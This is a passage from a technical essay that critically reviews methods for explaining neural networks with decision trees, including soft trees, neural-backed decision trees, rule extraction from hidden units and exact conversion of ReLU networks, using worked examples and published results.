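Frosst and Hinton use one of the trees to draw a conclusion about the game of Connect 4, rather than about the network. The filter at the root separates games in which the pieces lie towards the edges of the board from games in which they lie in the centre. Frosst and Hinton infer that these are two distinct types of game, which develop differently enough to be worth separating at the start. The tree's accuracy gives this some support, since earlier trees trained by gradient descent had reached only 76.50% at the same depth. But the balance penalty favours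 a roughly even split at the root whether or not there are two such types, and Frosst and Hinton do not report whether trees trained from other random starting weights learned the same first split.

Later work on distillation has had the same purpose. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, cite the soft tree as an example of distilling a network into a student whose form is restricted. Their student is a circuit of logic gates, and they discard the teacher after training. The student was more accurate than its teacher on some of their 20 datasets, which is an advantage in a model meant to replace the teacher.

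### How readable the path is

If the tree is meant to replace the network because people can follow its decisions, they need to be able to read the path from root to leaf. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each filter has 784 weights. A path of depth 8 contains eight filters, or 6,272 weights, and the whole tree has 255 filters and about 200,000 weights.

Some of the filters are easier to understand when displayed as pictures, such as the one that separates 3s from 8s. But the MNIST tree that Frosst and Hinton display has a depth of 4, while the tree that reached 96.76% accuracy has a depth of 8. For Connect 4, they show only the top two levels of the tree.

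Most tables of data can't be drawn as pictures. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, judges soft trees less interpretable than ordinary ones, especially at the level of single splits, and cites evidence that people struggle with explanations that involve more than three dimensions at once. According to Marton, using only the most probable leaf makes individual answers easier to explain but leaves the tree as a whole as hard to understand as before. Marton has a stake in this comparison, because the thesis proposes a competing method that trains hard trees. The thesis reports that in a standard test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a soft tree earned the full 500 points and the hard tree derived from it earned 128.

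Soft trees can be hard to read even when the task is small. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) first tried soft trees on an artificial task with two features and four classes. They trained the trees directly on labels, without a teacher network. A tree with 63 inner nodes and 445 parameters classified 90.35% of test cases correctly, compared with 97.80% for a network of similar size and 57.10% for a small ordinary tree. Moayyedi and Yang rate the interpretability of both the network and the soft tree as "little to none".

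They then converted soft trees into hard ones, a step they call freezing, by replacing each sigmoid with a yes-or-no test and each leaf's distribution with its most likely class. Freezing reduced the accuracy of the tree just described from 90.35% to 83.10%. For a tree whose inverse temperature rose from 1 to 100 during training, accuracy fell only from 91.85% to 91.80%. A single path can therefore describe a soft tree almost perfectly if training has made its decisions sharp.

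For the bridges themselves, Moayyedi and Yang trained a soft tree with 9,216 parameters to choose a yearly action for steel girders in a simulation. They penalised large weights, froze the tree and removed every node that made no difference. One test remained:

$$5.72\,s_1-0.663\,s_2-3.88\le 0$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of the girders in the best and second-best condition. If the inequality holds, the girders are repaired, and otherwise they get only routine maintenance. The average lifetime cost was 1,594 units with this rule, 1,577 with the full soft tree and 1,541 with a neural network, so simplifying the tree to this rule raised the cost by only about 1%.

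Even a single weighted test takes some care to read. In practice, the rule selects maintenance only when roughly 70% or more of the girders are in the best condition. Moayyedi and Yang comment that maintenance may be enough if the best condition is more common than the second-best, but with 60% of the girders in the best condition and 40% in the second-best, the left side is −0.71 and the rule selects repair.

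Yang measures how many features a node effectively uses. If $\rho_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the total absolute weight at a node, the effective number of features is $1/\sum_j\rho_j^2$. It equals 4 when the weight is spread evenly over four features, and 1 when a single feature has all of it. In soft trees for 64-pixel digit images, nodes averaged 45.28. Adding a penalty for spreading the weight reduced this to 9.06, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. On a wine dataset, the same approach cut the number from 8.94 to 1.54, but accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%. Even with the penalty, a path through the digit tree consists of six tests, each effectively using about nine pixels.

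In *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, Shamir (2025) applied trees of depth 3 to seven medical datasets and displayed only the features with the largest weights at each node. The resulting diagram is clear, but it leaves out weights that the tree also uses. Logistic regression, which needs only one weighted sum, did slightly better on average, with an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the soft trees and 0.83 for ordinary trees.

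*Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that tests on several features make trees shallower, and that derivatives show at which node each feature contributes to the answer, in which direction and by how much. This is mathematically correct, and a tree makes it easy to attribute contributions to particular nodes. But one can also compute derivatives for every unit of an ordinary network, and nobody considers networks readable for that reason. Tracing each contribution is of limited use when there are thousands of them.

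### Soft trees as local surrogates

Recent work also uses soft trees to explain a network that stays in use. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) builds on LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Frosst and Hinton had criticised this approach because it needs a new model for every region of interest.

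Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit an ordinary tree to the altered copies, convert it into an equivalent small network, replace its hard splits with soft ones, and refine it by gradient descent. They tested the soft tree on eight datasets, using it to explain a network with four hidden layers. They measured fidelity as the $R^2$ between each surrogate's outputs and the explained network's on the altered copies. The soft tree beat the ordinary tree on all eight datasets and a linear model on seven. Its scores ranged from 0.52 on the wine data to 0.96 on California house prices.

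They claim that a person can still trace the path from root to leaf when the splits are soft. Their own illustration gives a reason to doubt this. When they softened the splits of an ordinary tree without refining it, the boundaries between its classes became badly distorted, so the path through the original tree no longer accounted for the answers. Refinement restored sensible boundaries, but every leaf still contributes to the output.

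The explanations also varied from run to run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the procedure on the same inputs with new random copies and compared the resulting lists of feature importances. On digit images, the average similarity was 0.82 for soft trees and 0.96 for ordinary trees, where 1 means the lists are proportional. The researchers suggest that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. But the network is the same in every run, so when two runs give conflicting explanations of one prediction, at most one can describe how the network made it.

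## Neural-backed decision trees and the path read off the final layer

A soft tree works directly on the input and either replaces the network or is used alongside it. A neural-backed decision tree (NBDT), which Wan and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2021, keeps the network and changes only its final layer. The tree computes its path from the network's own numbers, so there is better reason to think that its path describes the network than that the path of a surrogate fitted to the network's answers does.

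### Building a tree over the classes

The final layer of a classifier has one weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ for each class $k$. Leaving out the bias, the logit of class $k$ is $z_k=\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. Two classes whose weight vectors point in similar directions tend to get high logits on the same images.

Wan and colleagues use this similarity to group the classes. They scale every weight vector to length 1 and apply agglomerative clustering, which starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until one is left. The record of merges is a tree, called the induced hierarchy. With four classes, the procedure might merge cat with dog, then car with plane, and then the two pairs. The procedure doesn't use images or the names of the classes.

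Each leaf keeps the weight vector of its class. An inner node $i$ gets the average of the vectors of all the leaves below it, a set written $L(i)$:

$$\mathbf{n}_i=\frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k\in L(i)}\mathbf{w}_k$$

At each node, a softmax over the children $C(i)$ gives the probability of moving to child $j$:

$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{\mathbf{n}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}}}{\sum_{m\in C(i)}e^{\mathbf{n}_m\cdot\mathbf{x}}}$$

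Hard inference follows the most probable child at every node until it reaches a leaf. Soft inference picks the leaf with the highest path probability, as in a soft tree. Wan and colleagues prefer soft inference because it can recover from a mistake at an uncertain node near the root.

The names of the inner nodes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. A node above dog and cat gets the most specific concept that covers both, "mammal". Some groups have no suitable noun, such as pencils and wires, which may end up together because both are cylindrical. Wan and colleagues could name only some of the nodes for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

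### A worked example

An appendix to the NBDT paper contains a short derivation that matters a great deal for the process claim. Because $\mathbf{n}_i$ is an average, the score of a node is

$$\mathbf{n}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=\frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k\in L(i)}\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}=\frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k\in L(i)}z_k$$

A node's score is the mean of the logits of the classes below it, so Wan and colleagues run the tree on the logits alone.

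Suppose an image has logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog, 2.8 for car and 2.6 for plane. "Animal" then scores 2.5 and "vehicle" 2.7, so the root gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55.

| Class | Logit | Network's probability | Steps in the tree | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 0.63 | animal 0.45, cat 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.03 | animal 0.45, dog 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Car | 2.8 | 0.19 | vehicle 0.55, car 0.55 | 0.30 |
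| Plane | 2.6 | 0.15 | vehicle 0.55, plane 0.45 | 0.25 |

Hard inference goes to "vehicle" and then to "car". Soft inference and the ordinary network both give "cat".

Hard inference doesn't choose "cat" because the low dog logit lowers the mean for "animal". If the dog logit were 1.5 instead of 1, "animal" would score 2.75 and hard inference would give "cat". So a lower dog logit makes the tree less likely to classify the image as an animal.

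Soft inference gives the same answer as the network here, but the path to that answer takes the less probable branch at the root, as in the soft tree for 3s and 8s. The root gives the animal branch a probability of 0.45, while the network's own probability that the image shows an animal, found by adding its probabilities for cat and dog, is 0.66.

### What "sequence" can mean here

Wan and colleagues describe the final layer of an NBDT as running a sequence of decision rules. In their implementation, the network computes the logits of all the classes before the tree makes its first decision. The tree then averages and compares those logits.

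A program could also run the same tree from the top down, computing the scores for "animal" and "vehicle" directly from their weight vectors, and the scores for cat and dog only after choosing "animal". Apart from rounding, it would produce the same paths and answers on every input as a program that scores the classes first, but it would choose between "animal" and "vehicle" before scoring any class. Even this program starts only after the rest of the network has finished. In ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, 17 layers run before the first decision.

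Under soft inference, the order within the tree doesn't matter either, since 0.45 × 0.95 equals 0.95 × 0.45. Later choices do depend on earlier ones in hard inference, because the choice at the root determines which classes remain possible.

With a small change to the method, a tree built on the final layer can reproduce the network's softmax probabilities exactly, whatever its structure. The change is to replace the mean of the logits at each node with $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, taken over the classes below it. In the example, one could group cat with car and dog with plane, even though these groups make no semantic sense. The first group would get a probability of 0.814, and cat would get 0.769 within it, which gives 0.626, the same as the network. Since every tree over the same classes is functionally equivalent to the network under soft inference, perfect agreement can't show which of them,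 if any, describes how the network decides.

The case for NBDTs doesn't rest on agreement, because Wan and colleagues intend the tree to be the classifier that people use. If a hospital installs an NBDT with hard inference, the system's answer is the leaf at the end of the path, so the path correctly describes how the last step produces the answer, which no surrogate tree can do. The intermediate decisions can also be informative when the final answer has to be wrong. When Wan and colleagues show a zebra to a model whose ten classes do not include zebras, the path correctly passes through "animal" and "ungulate" (hoofed animal).

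This defence covers only the last step. The earlier layers have already turned pixels into features that let one weighted sum per class tell cats from cars, and the path doesn't show how they did it. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) distinguishes two ingredients of a decision tree, the branches that route an input and the hierarchy over classes, and notes that a network can use the hierarchy without the branches. The layers below an NBDT's tree have no such branches, so every image goes through all of them.

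### Retraining the network to fit the tree

Reading a tree off an ordinary network often gives poor results. Wan and colleagues get good accuracy by training the network with an additional term, the tree supervision loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_t\,\text{CE}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{pred}},\mathcal{D}_{\text{label}})+\omega_t\,\text{CE}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{nbdt}},\mathcal{D}_{\text{label}})$$

CE is cross-entropy, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pred}}$ is the network's ordinary class probabilities, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{nbdt}}$ is the path probabilities from soft inference, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{label}}$ is the correct label. The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks during training. The weight $\omega_t$ starts at zero and grows, because the tree term slows learning while the final-layer weights are still meaningless.

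The table shows test accuracies for ResNet18. CIFAR10 is a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR100, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Hard tree, no tree loss | Soft tree, no tree loss | Hard tree, with tree loss | Soft tree, with tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.97% | 94.32% | 94.38% | 94.50% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR100 | 75.92% | 57.63% | 61.93% | 74.29% | 77.09% |
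| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 39.57% | 45.51% | 61.60% | 63.77% |

The paper's main text gives 64.23% for the last entry. Larger networks show a similar pattern. On CIFAR100, a WideResNet reached 82.09% as an ordinary network and 82.97% as a soft tree trained with the tree loss. The corresponding figures for an EfficientNet on ImageNet were 77.23% and 76.60%.

With ten classes, the tree is nearly as accurate as the network even without the extra loss. With 100 classes, the tree is 14 points less accurate under soft inference, so it and the network give different answers on at least 14% of test images, although both use the same logits. On TinyImageNet, the hard tree differs from the network on at least 24.5% of images. For these two datasets, the path read off the ordinary network does not reliably predict even the network's answers.

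Training with the tree loss largely closes the gap, but it produces a different network. The worked example shows how. If the image really is a cat, ordinary training lowers the logit for dog. The tree loss pushes it the other way. Its derivative with respect to that logit is

$$-\tfrac12\big(1-p(\text{animal})\big)+p(\text{dog}\mid\text{animal})=-0.27+0.05\approx-0.23$$

and because the derivative is negative, gradient descent raises the logit. A higher score for dog makes "animal" more probable at the root, and at this stage that outweighs the extra competition for cat. The tree loss thus rearranges the class scores to suit the tree, whether or not the network grouped them that way before.

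For most of their models, Wan and colleagues retrain the network from scratch with the tree loss. The tree then gets its shape from the first network's weights and its answers from the second network. Someone who wants to explain a CIFAR100 network already in use has to choose between a tree with 61.93% accuracy and a tree for a different network. Even without its tree, the retrained network is slightly more accurate than the original, at 76.96%.

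High accuracy after retraining is also weak evidence that the first network contained the tree, because a network can adapt nearly as well to a tree that isn't derived from any network's weights. When Wan and colleagues used one such tree, WordNet's hierarchy, accuracy was 94.37% on CIFAR10 and 74.08% on CIFAR100, compared with 94.82% and 77.09% for the induced hierarchy.

Wan and colleagues claim that the tree loss forces the model to learn high-level concepts. Training with this loss adjusts all the weights, so earlier layers may come to represent "animal" more clearly. But the loss depends only on the final scores, so any computation that produces suitable scores satisfies it.

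### Testing what a node responds to

A label such as "animal" is a guess based on the classes below a node. Wan and colleagues propose a test with four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the node, for example that it separates animals from vehicles.
2. Collect images of animals and vehicles from classes that were not in the training data, such as elephants.
3. Pass the images through the node and check whether each goes to the child that the hypothesis predicts.
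4. Count the share that do. If it is low, try another hypothesis.

The hypothesis can fail this test, which is an advantage over naming a node after its leaves. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR10, 80% to 95% of the images from unseen CIFAR100 classes went to the predicted side of the animal/vehicle node.

Wan and colleagues also compared a ResNet18 tree with an ordinary ResNet18 on classes from TinyImageNet. For the ordinary network, they checked whether its predicted class belonged to the right group.

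| Distinction | Unseen classes | Ordinary network | Tree node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or other vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because all ten CIFAR10 classes are animals or vehicles, so both models must choose between the same two groups. In the other rows, the ordinary network can also choose a class outside both groups. For example, it can wrongly call a bear a truck, whereas the tree's node can only choose between carnivore and ungulate.

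Even the first row does not show why the tree did better, because the two models differ both in their training and in how they produce the answer. Averaging the ordinary network's logits for animals and for vehicles would separate the two effects.

The test does not reliably distinguish a category from its usual surroundings. Photographs of vehicles often show water, sky or road, so a node that responds to the background can score well on unseen vehicles. When Wan and colleagues gave their model images of seashores, which contain no vehicle, it sent 88% of them to a part of the tree they describe as "vehicle with blue context", mostly to "ship". It sent 90% of teddy bears to "animal", probably because of their colour and texture.

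*SegNBDT* (Wan, Ho and colleagues, 2020), by several of the same researchers, says the "one major limitation" of NBDTs is that labels like "animal or vehicle" are only hypotheses, because nothing ties a node's rule to the content of the image. Their extension labels every pixel of an image. To find which parts of objects matter to each node, they scramble the pixels of one kind of part, such as wheels, and measure how much worse the node performs. This test connects a node with the input but doesn't examine the layers in between.

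Some induced hierarchies do not suggest any plausible hypothesis. The tree from a ResNet10 with 93.64% accuracy on CIFAR10 put frog, cat and airplane in one group, while the tree from a WideResNet with 97.62% accuracy separated all the animals from all the vehicles. Wan and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks have more sensible trees, and that the tree of a weak network cannot explain a strong one. But two networks are little evidence for a general rule. The ResNet10 tree may instead look odd because the clustering always returns a tree, even when the weights contain no meaningful hierarchy. The ResNet10 classified more than nine in ten images correctly, and it would be surprising if it did so by first separating frogs, cats and airplanes from the other classes.

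*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) gives another reason for doubt. It reports that when training continues after a network classifies its training data almost perfectly, the weight vectors of the classes move towards equal angles from each other. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.11 for ten classes. If the network reached this limit, all classes would be equally far apart, and the clustering would have only tied distances to group them by.

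*Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) compared distances between classes in a ResNet-50's features with their distances in WordNet. In the top layers, the correlation rose to about 0.6 by the middle of training and then declined. The hierarchy may therefore become less sensible late in training, even as the network becomes more accurate.

Some structure remains despite collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR10 classes into five labels, trained a network on those labels, and recovered the original ten classes by clustering its last-layer representations. But that structure lies in small differences between the representations of images with the same label, while an induced hierarchy uses the angles between the labels' weight vectors.

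### What the paths did for users

Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. In their survey, respondents who saw the tree's decisions spotted the misclassified image 237 times out of 600.

The survey hid the last decision on each path, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur. If the survey images had the same share of these errors, respondents could only have guessed on about 222 of the 600 cases, and would have found about 74 of those errors by luck. They would then have found 163 of the other 378, or 43%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The paths helped, but people still missed most of the mistakes that the paths should have revealed.

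The second survey used photographs so blurred that people working alone gave only 163 correct responses out of 600. Respondents then saw the network's answer with a saliency map and the tree's answer with its path, and the number of correct responses rose to 255. Wan and colleagues had chosen the images so that only the tree was right in 30% of cases, only the network in another 30%, and neither in the remaining 40%. Respondents agreed with the tree 312 times (52%) and with the network 167 times (28%), although the two were right equally often.

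Wan and colleagues present this as an improvement in trust, but nothing in this survey justified trusting the tree more than the network. The published totals do not show how many of the 312 responses were correct, so it is unclear whether the paths helped people decide when to follow the tree or just made its answers more persuasive.

A third survey suggests that people trusted the tree partly because its explanations were persuasive. It showed people images on which the tree and the network gave the same answer, along with each one's explanation, and asked which they trusted. Among the 374 who chose one of the two, 65.9% preferred the tree. When the shared answer was wrong, 73.5% did.

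Paths were more clearly useful for finding ambiguous images. Wan and colleagues looked for ImageNet pictures where the tree was very uncertain at one node and very certain at others. About half of the most extreme examples contained two objects, either of which could reasonably have been the label. This method works whether or not the network decides in the tree's order, because it requires only that the probabilities reflect the picture's content.

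### Whether earlier layers settle the broad category first

If an image network classified an image as an animal before classifying it as a cat, information about the broad category should appear in an earlier layer than information about the class. Researchers often check this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a category from the activations of one layer.

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) studied AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow image network. Linear classifiers on its early layers separated broad groups of ImageNet classes almost as well as the output layer did, but telling similar classes apart required deeper layers. When they added branches that trained early layers to recognise broad groups, the share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five answers fell from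 19.6% to 13.0%. The network used the branches only during training.

Malashin and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes on later layers of ResNet-50 were better at both the broad and the fine distinctions. They divided the ImageNet classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others. Even on the broad distinction, no intermediate layer came close to the top layers. The results may conflict because the networks differ greatly in depth, or because of how the classes were grouped and what counts as "almost as well".

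Both teams found that networks learn broad categories early in training. In the later study, ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the three broad groups after 6 passes through the training data, but needed 64 passes for three random groups of the same sizes. This result doesn't support the process claim, because it concerns the order in which a network acquires abilities during training. Once trained, the network may use all of these abilities at the same stage of processing an image.

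The best evidence for a tree-like order comes from Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*. They ran 90,000 ImageNet pictures from 300 classes through ResNet152 and looked for density peaks, regions where many images have similar activations. At layer 34 there was a single peak. By layer 97 there were two large ones, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artifacts, and at layer 142 they still contained 97% of the images. They then broke up quickly, into peaks for groups such as dogs and four-wheeled vehicles at layer 145 and about one peak per class by layer 152.

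This looks a lot like a path from the root of a tree to a leaf, but the first split, between animals and artifacts, is quite inaccurate. Doimo and colleagues measured how well the peaks matched the categories with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. For animals and artifacts it was only 0.22. If the two groups were the same size, that would mean about 73% of the images were in the right group. A hard tree with a first split this inaccurate would misclassify at least a quarter of its inputs.

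The sharp break-up into classes may also be specific to complex datasets. The same kind of network showed a much more gradual change on CIFAR10, the dataset used in many of the NBDT examples.

Peaks and probes also measure different things. A layer can contain enough information to separate animals from artifacts even when the images don't form two clusters. Images can also form rough clusters that a probe sorts less accurately than the output layer does.

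In some models the order seems to be reversed. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) examines how LLaVA and InternVL, two models that process both images and text, internally represent the scene an object belongs to when the picture shows only that object. The specific scene was detectable in nearly all layers of both models. The broader type of scene became detectable later in InternVL, and only in the last few layers of LLaVA. These measurements translate internal states into the model's vocabulary, so they can miss information stored in another form. Inferring a scene from an object is also a different task from naming the object.

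Even if a network consistently formed broad categories before fine ones, that would not show that the fine decision depends on the broad one. ResNets have connections that carry information past intermediate layers, so a network could form a cluster of animals at layer 97 and still identify a cat from features unrelated to that cluster. Testing for dependence requires changing the "animal" information inside the network, for example with an interchange intervention, and checking whether the final answer changes as the tree predicts.

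## Trees built from the network's own units

The tree in an NBDT starts only after the last hidden layer. Other methods build their rules from the hidden units, so at some stage their tests refer to values the network computes. Researchers call these methods decompositional, and they call methods like TREPAN, which use only the network's outputs, pedagogical.

### Rules that pass through the hidden layers

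With a single hidden layer, extraction takes three steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network, and fit a tree that predicts the network's answers from the activations of the hidden units. One path might give the rule "if unit 3 is above 0.4 and unit 7 is at most 0.1, answer yes".
2. For each condition in the rule, fit another tree that predicts from the input features whether the condition holds. For example, unit 3 might exceed 0.4 roughly when age is above 50 and blood pressure is above 140.
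3. Replace the conditions on units with these conditions on features. The result is a rule that leads from the input to the answer.

CRED, an early method, handles one hidden layer. DeepRED extends it to deeper networks by repeating the replacement layer by layer from the output to the input. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) explain in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* that this becomes unmanageable because several rules can replace each condition, and DeepRED has to form every combination of them. If a rule has three conditions and ten rules replace each one, the result is 1,000 rules, whose conditions need replacing at the next layer down.

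Their own method, ECLAIRE, avoids the combinations. It fits a separate tree for every hidden layer, each predicting the network's final answer from that layer's activations. For each rule in these trees, it labels every training input by whether the input meets all the rule's conditions, then fits one tree to predict that label from the input features. It pools the resulting rules from all the layers and classifies a new input by their majority vote.

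The table compares ECLAIRE with a variant of DeepRED and with C5.0, a successor of C4.5 that here learned only from the network's answers. The percentages are fidelities on test data, and the numbers in brackets are average rule counts.

| Task | C5.0 on the network's answers | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-feature task | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) |
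| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) |
| Particle detection, MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) |
| Particle detection, MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letter recognition | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) |

The hidden units helped most on the artificial task. Each of its 1,000 examples has ten features, and the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Neither feature predicts the label on its own, so no first split scores well in an ordinary tree-building algorithm, and C5.0 found no rules with any conditions. The network's hidden units already combine the two features, so the algorithm can split on those combinations.

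On the other tasks, using the hidden units raised fidelity by at most two points and always required more rules. On letter recognition, it lowered fidelity, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues raised fidelity on that task to 64.7% by letting ECLAIRE treat the raw input as another layer.

ECLAIRE's rules are a poor basis for claiming that extracted rules show how a network decides. ECLAIRE has higher fidelity than DeepRED but keeps less of the network's structure. DeepRED works through the layers in sequence, while ECLAIRE treats them as separate views of the data and ignores their order. ECLAIRE's final rules mention only input features and are combined by majority vote, which the network doesn't use. On the artificial task, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules, although four would be enough to describe the correct answer.

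Feature-Guided Analysis leaves its rules as conditions on units instead of translating them into input features. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier study of this method with different networks and data. For each digit in MNIST, the method fits a tree that predicts from unit activations whether an image shows that digit. It considers only leaves where all the training images have the same label, and takes its rule from the one with the most images.

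The rules for single digits and four groups of digits were very precise. On average, 99.6% of the test images that met a rule's conditions showed what the rule predicted, compared with about 75% in the original study of runway and road images. But the MNIST rules covered only 60.3% of the images they should have, and had 23.4 conditions on average. The rule for digits containing a circle (0, 6, 8 and 9) covered 30% of the images of those digits, little more than the share of a single digit, so it may describe one of the four digits rather than the circle they share.

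The rules also explain less than their precision suggests. In six of the ten rules for single digits, the first condition sets a minimum for a unit in the last layer that appears to be the digit's own logit. For example, the rule for 3 first requires the unit for 3 to exceed 7.00, which tells us little more than that the network answers "3" when its score for 3 is high. Formica and colleagues also removed misclassified images before they built the trees, so the rules don't describe how the network makes mistakes. A unit can also help a tree predict a digit even if the network's answer doesn't depend on that unit.

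### Converting a network into an exact tree

For some networks, no approximation is necessary. A ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and outputs the sum itself otherwise. It is active in the second case. If we know which units in the first layer are active, we can write the weighted sums of the second layer as

$$\mathbf{z}_2=W_2A_1(W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2$$

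Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ are the weights and biases of the two layers, and $A_1$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Once $A_1$ is fixed, $\mathbf{z}_2$ consists of weighted sums of the input features. The same holds for every later layer, so the whole network up to its output is a linear function for each pattern of active units.

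Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, use this to convert a network into a tree, with a method they call EC-DT. The root tests whether the first unit's weighted sum is above zero, the next level tests the second unit, and so on through the layer. On each path, the method then removes the connections from inactive units, combines the remaining weights, and tests the units of the next layer as weighted sums of the input features. After the last hidden layer, it computes the output in the same way. Finally, it discards every path whose conditions contradict each other. (The printed pseudocode has its two inequalities the wrong way round, so that an inactive unit gets the condition "above zero".)

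The resulting tree computes the same function as the network because of the way it is built. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) states this equivalence as a theorem for fully connected networks with a single output unit.

Nguyen and colleagues applied EC-DT to networks with two hidden layers of five units each, trained on 18 datasets and on steering a simulated sheepdog. Fidelity was 100% in every case. Ten units can form $2^{10}=1{,}024$ on/off patterns, but the average number of rules ranged from about 10 to 110 across the datasets and was 232 and 282 for the sheepdog's two behaviours.

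Geometry explains part of the difference. With two input features, each first-layer unit divides the plane along a straight line. Five lines can create at most 16 regions, so five units can produce at most 16 of their 32 patterns. When there are at least as many features as first-layer units, all of that layer's patterns can occur.

The exact rules are long, with 9 to 11 conditions each, and each condition is a weighted sum of features. On a dataset about whether a room is occupied, the exact conversion gave 13.5 rules on average with 11 conditions each. A C5.0 tree fitted to the network's answers had 2.5 rules with 1.2 conditions each, and matched the network on 99.95% of test inputs. The C5.0 tree is by far the better summary, and only someone interested in the network's internal computation has a reason to prefer the exact tree.

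### Four exact trees for one small network

A network with two hidden units is small enough to convert by hand. Its units are

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

and it answers "yes" if $h_1-h_2$ is above 0. There are four patterns:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1-h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | $0$ | no |
| inactive | active | $-(x_1-x_2)$, always negative | no |
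| active | inactive | $x_1+x_2-1$, always positive | yes |
| active | active | $2x_2-1$ | yes if $x_2>0.5$ |

Suppose the tree tests $h_1$ first, by checking whether $x_1+x_2>1$. If not, it outputs "no", whatever $h_2$ is. If so, it tests whether $x_1>x_2$. If that is false, it outputs "yes", and if it is true, it then tests whether $x_2>0.5$.

If the tree tests $h_2$ first, it begins with $x_1>x_2$ and must then test $x_1+x_2>1$ on both branches. When both conditions hold, it also checks whether $x_2>0.5$.

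This second tree contains a redundant test. If $x_1>x_2$ and $x_2>0.5$, then $x_1+x_2$ must be above 1. A shorter tree can therefore test $x_1>x_2$ first, then only $x_2>0.5$ if that is true, or only $x_1+x_2>1$ if it is false.

An even smaller tree needs two tests, because the network outputs "yes" exactly when $x_2>0.5$ and $x_1+x_2>1$. Neither test is the threshold of $h_2$.

All four trees give the network's answer on every possible input, but their paths differ. For $x_1=0.4$ and $x_2=0.2$, the answer is "no", and the trees give these reasons:

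| Tree | Tests in the tree | Path for this input |
|---|---|---|
| Tests $h_1$ first | 3 | $x_1+x_2\le1$ |
| Tests $h_2$ first | 4 | $x_1>x_2$, then $x_1+x_2\le1$ |
| Shorter tree | 3 | $x_1>x_2$, then $x_2\le0.5$ |
| Smallest tree | 2 | $x_2\le0.5$ |

The network computes both units at once, getting 0 for $h_1$ and 0.2 for $h_2$, and subtracts the second from the first, so it doesn't follow any of these sequences. The two smaller trees also compare $x_2$ with 0.5, a test that plays no part in the network's computation for this input. The test comes from the formula $2x_2-1$, which applies only when both units are active. Here the formula would give −0.6, while the network's output is −0.2.

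### RENTT and the size of the trees

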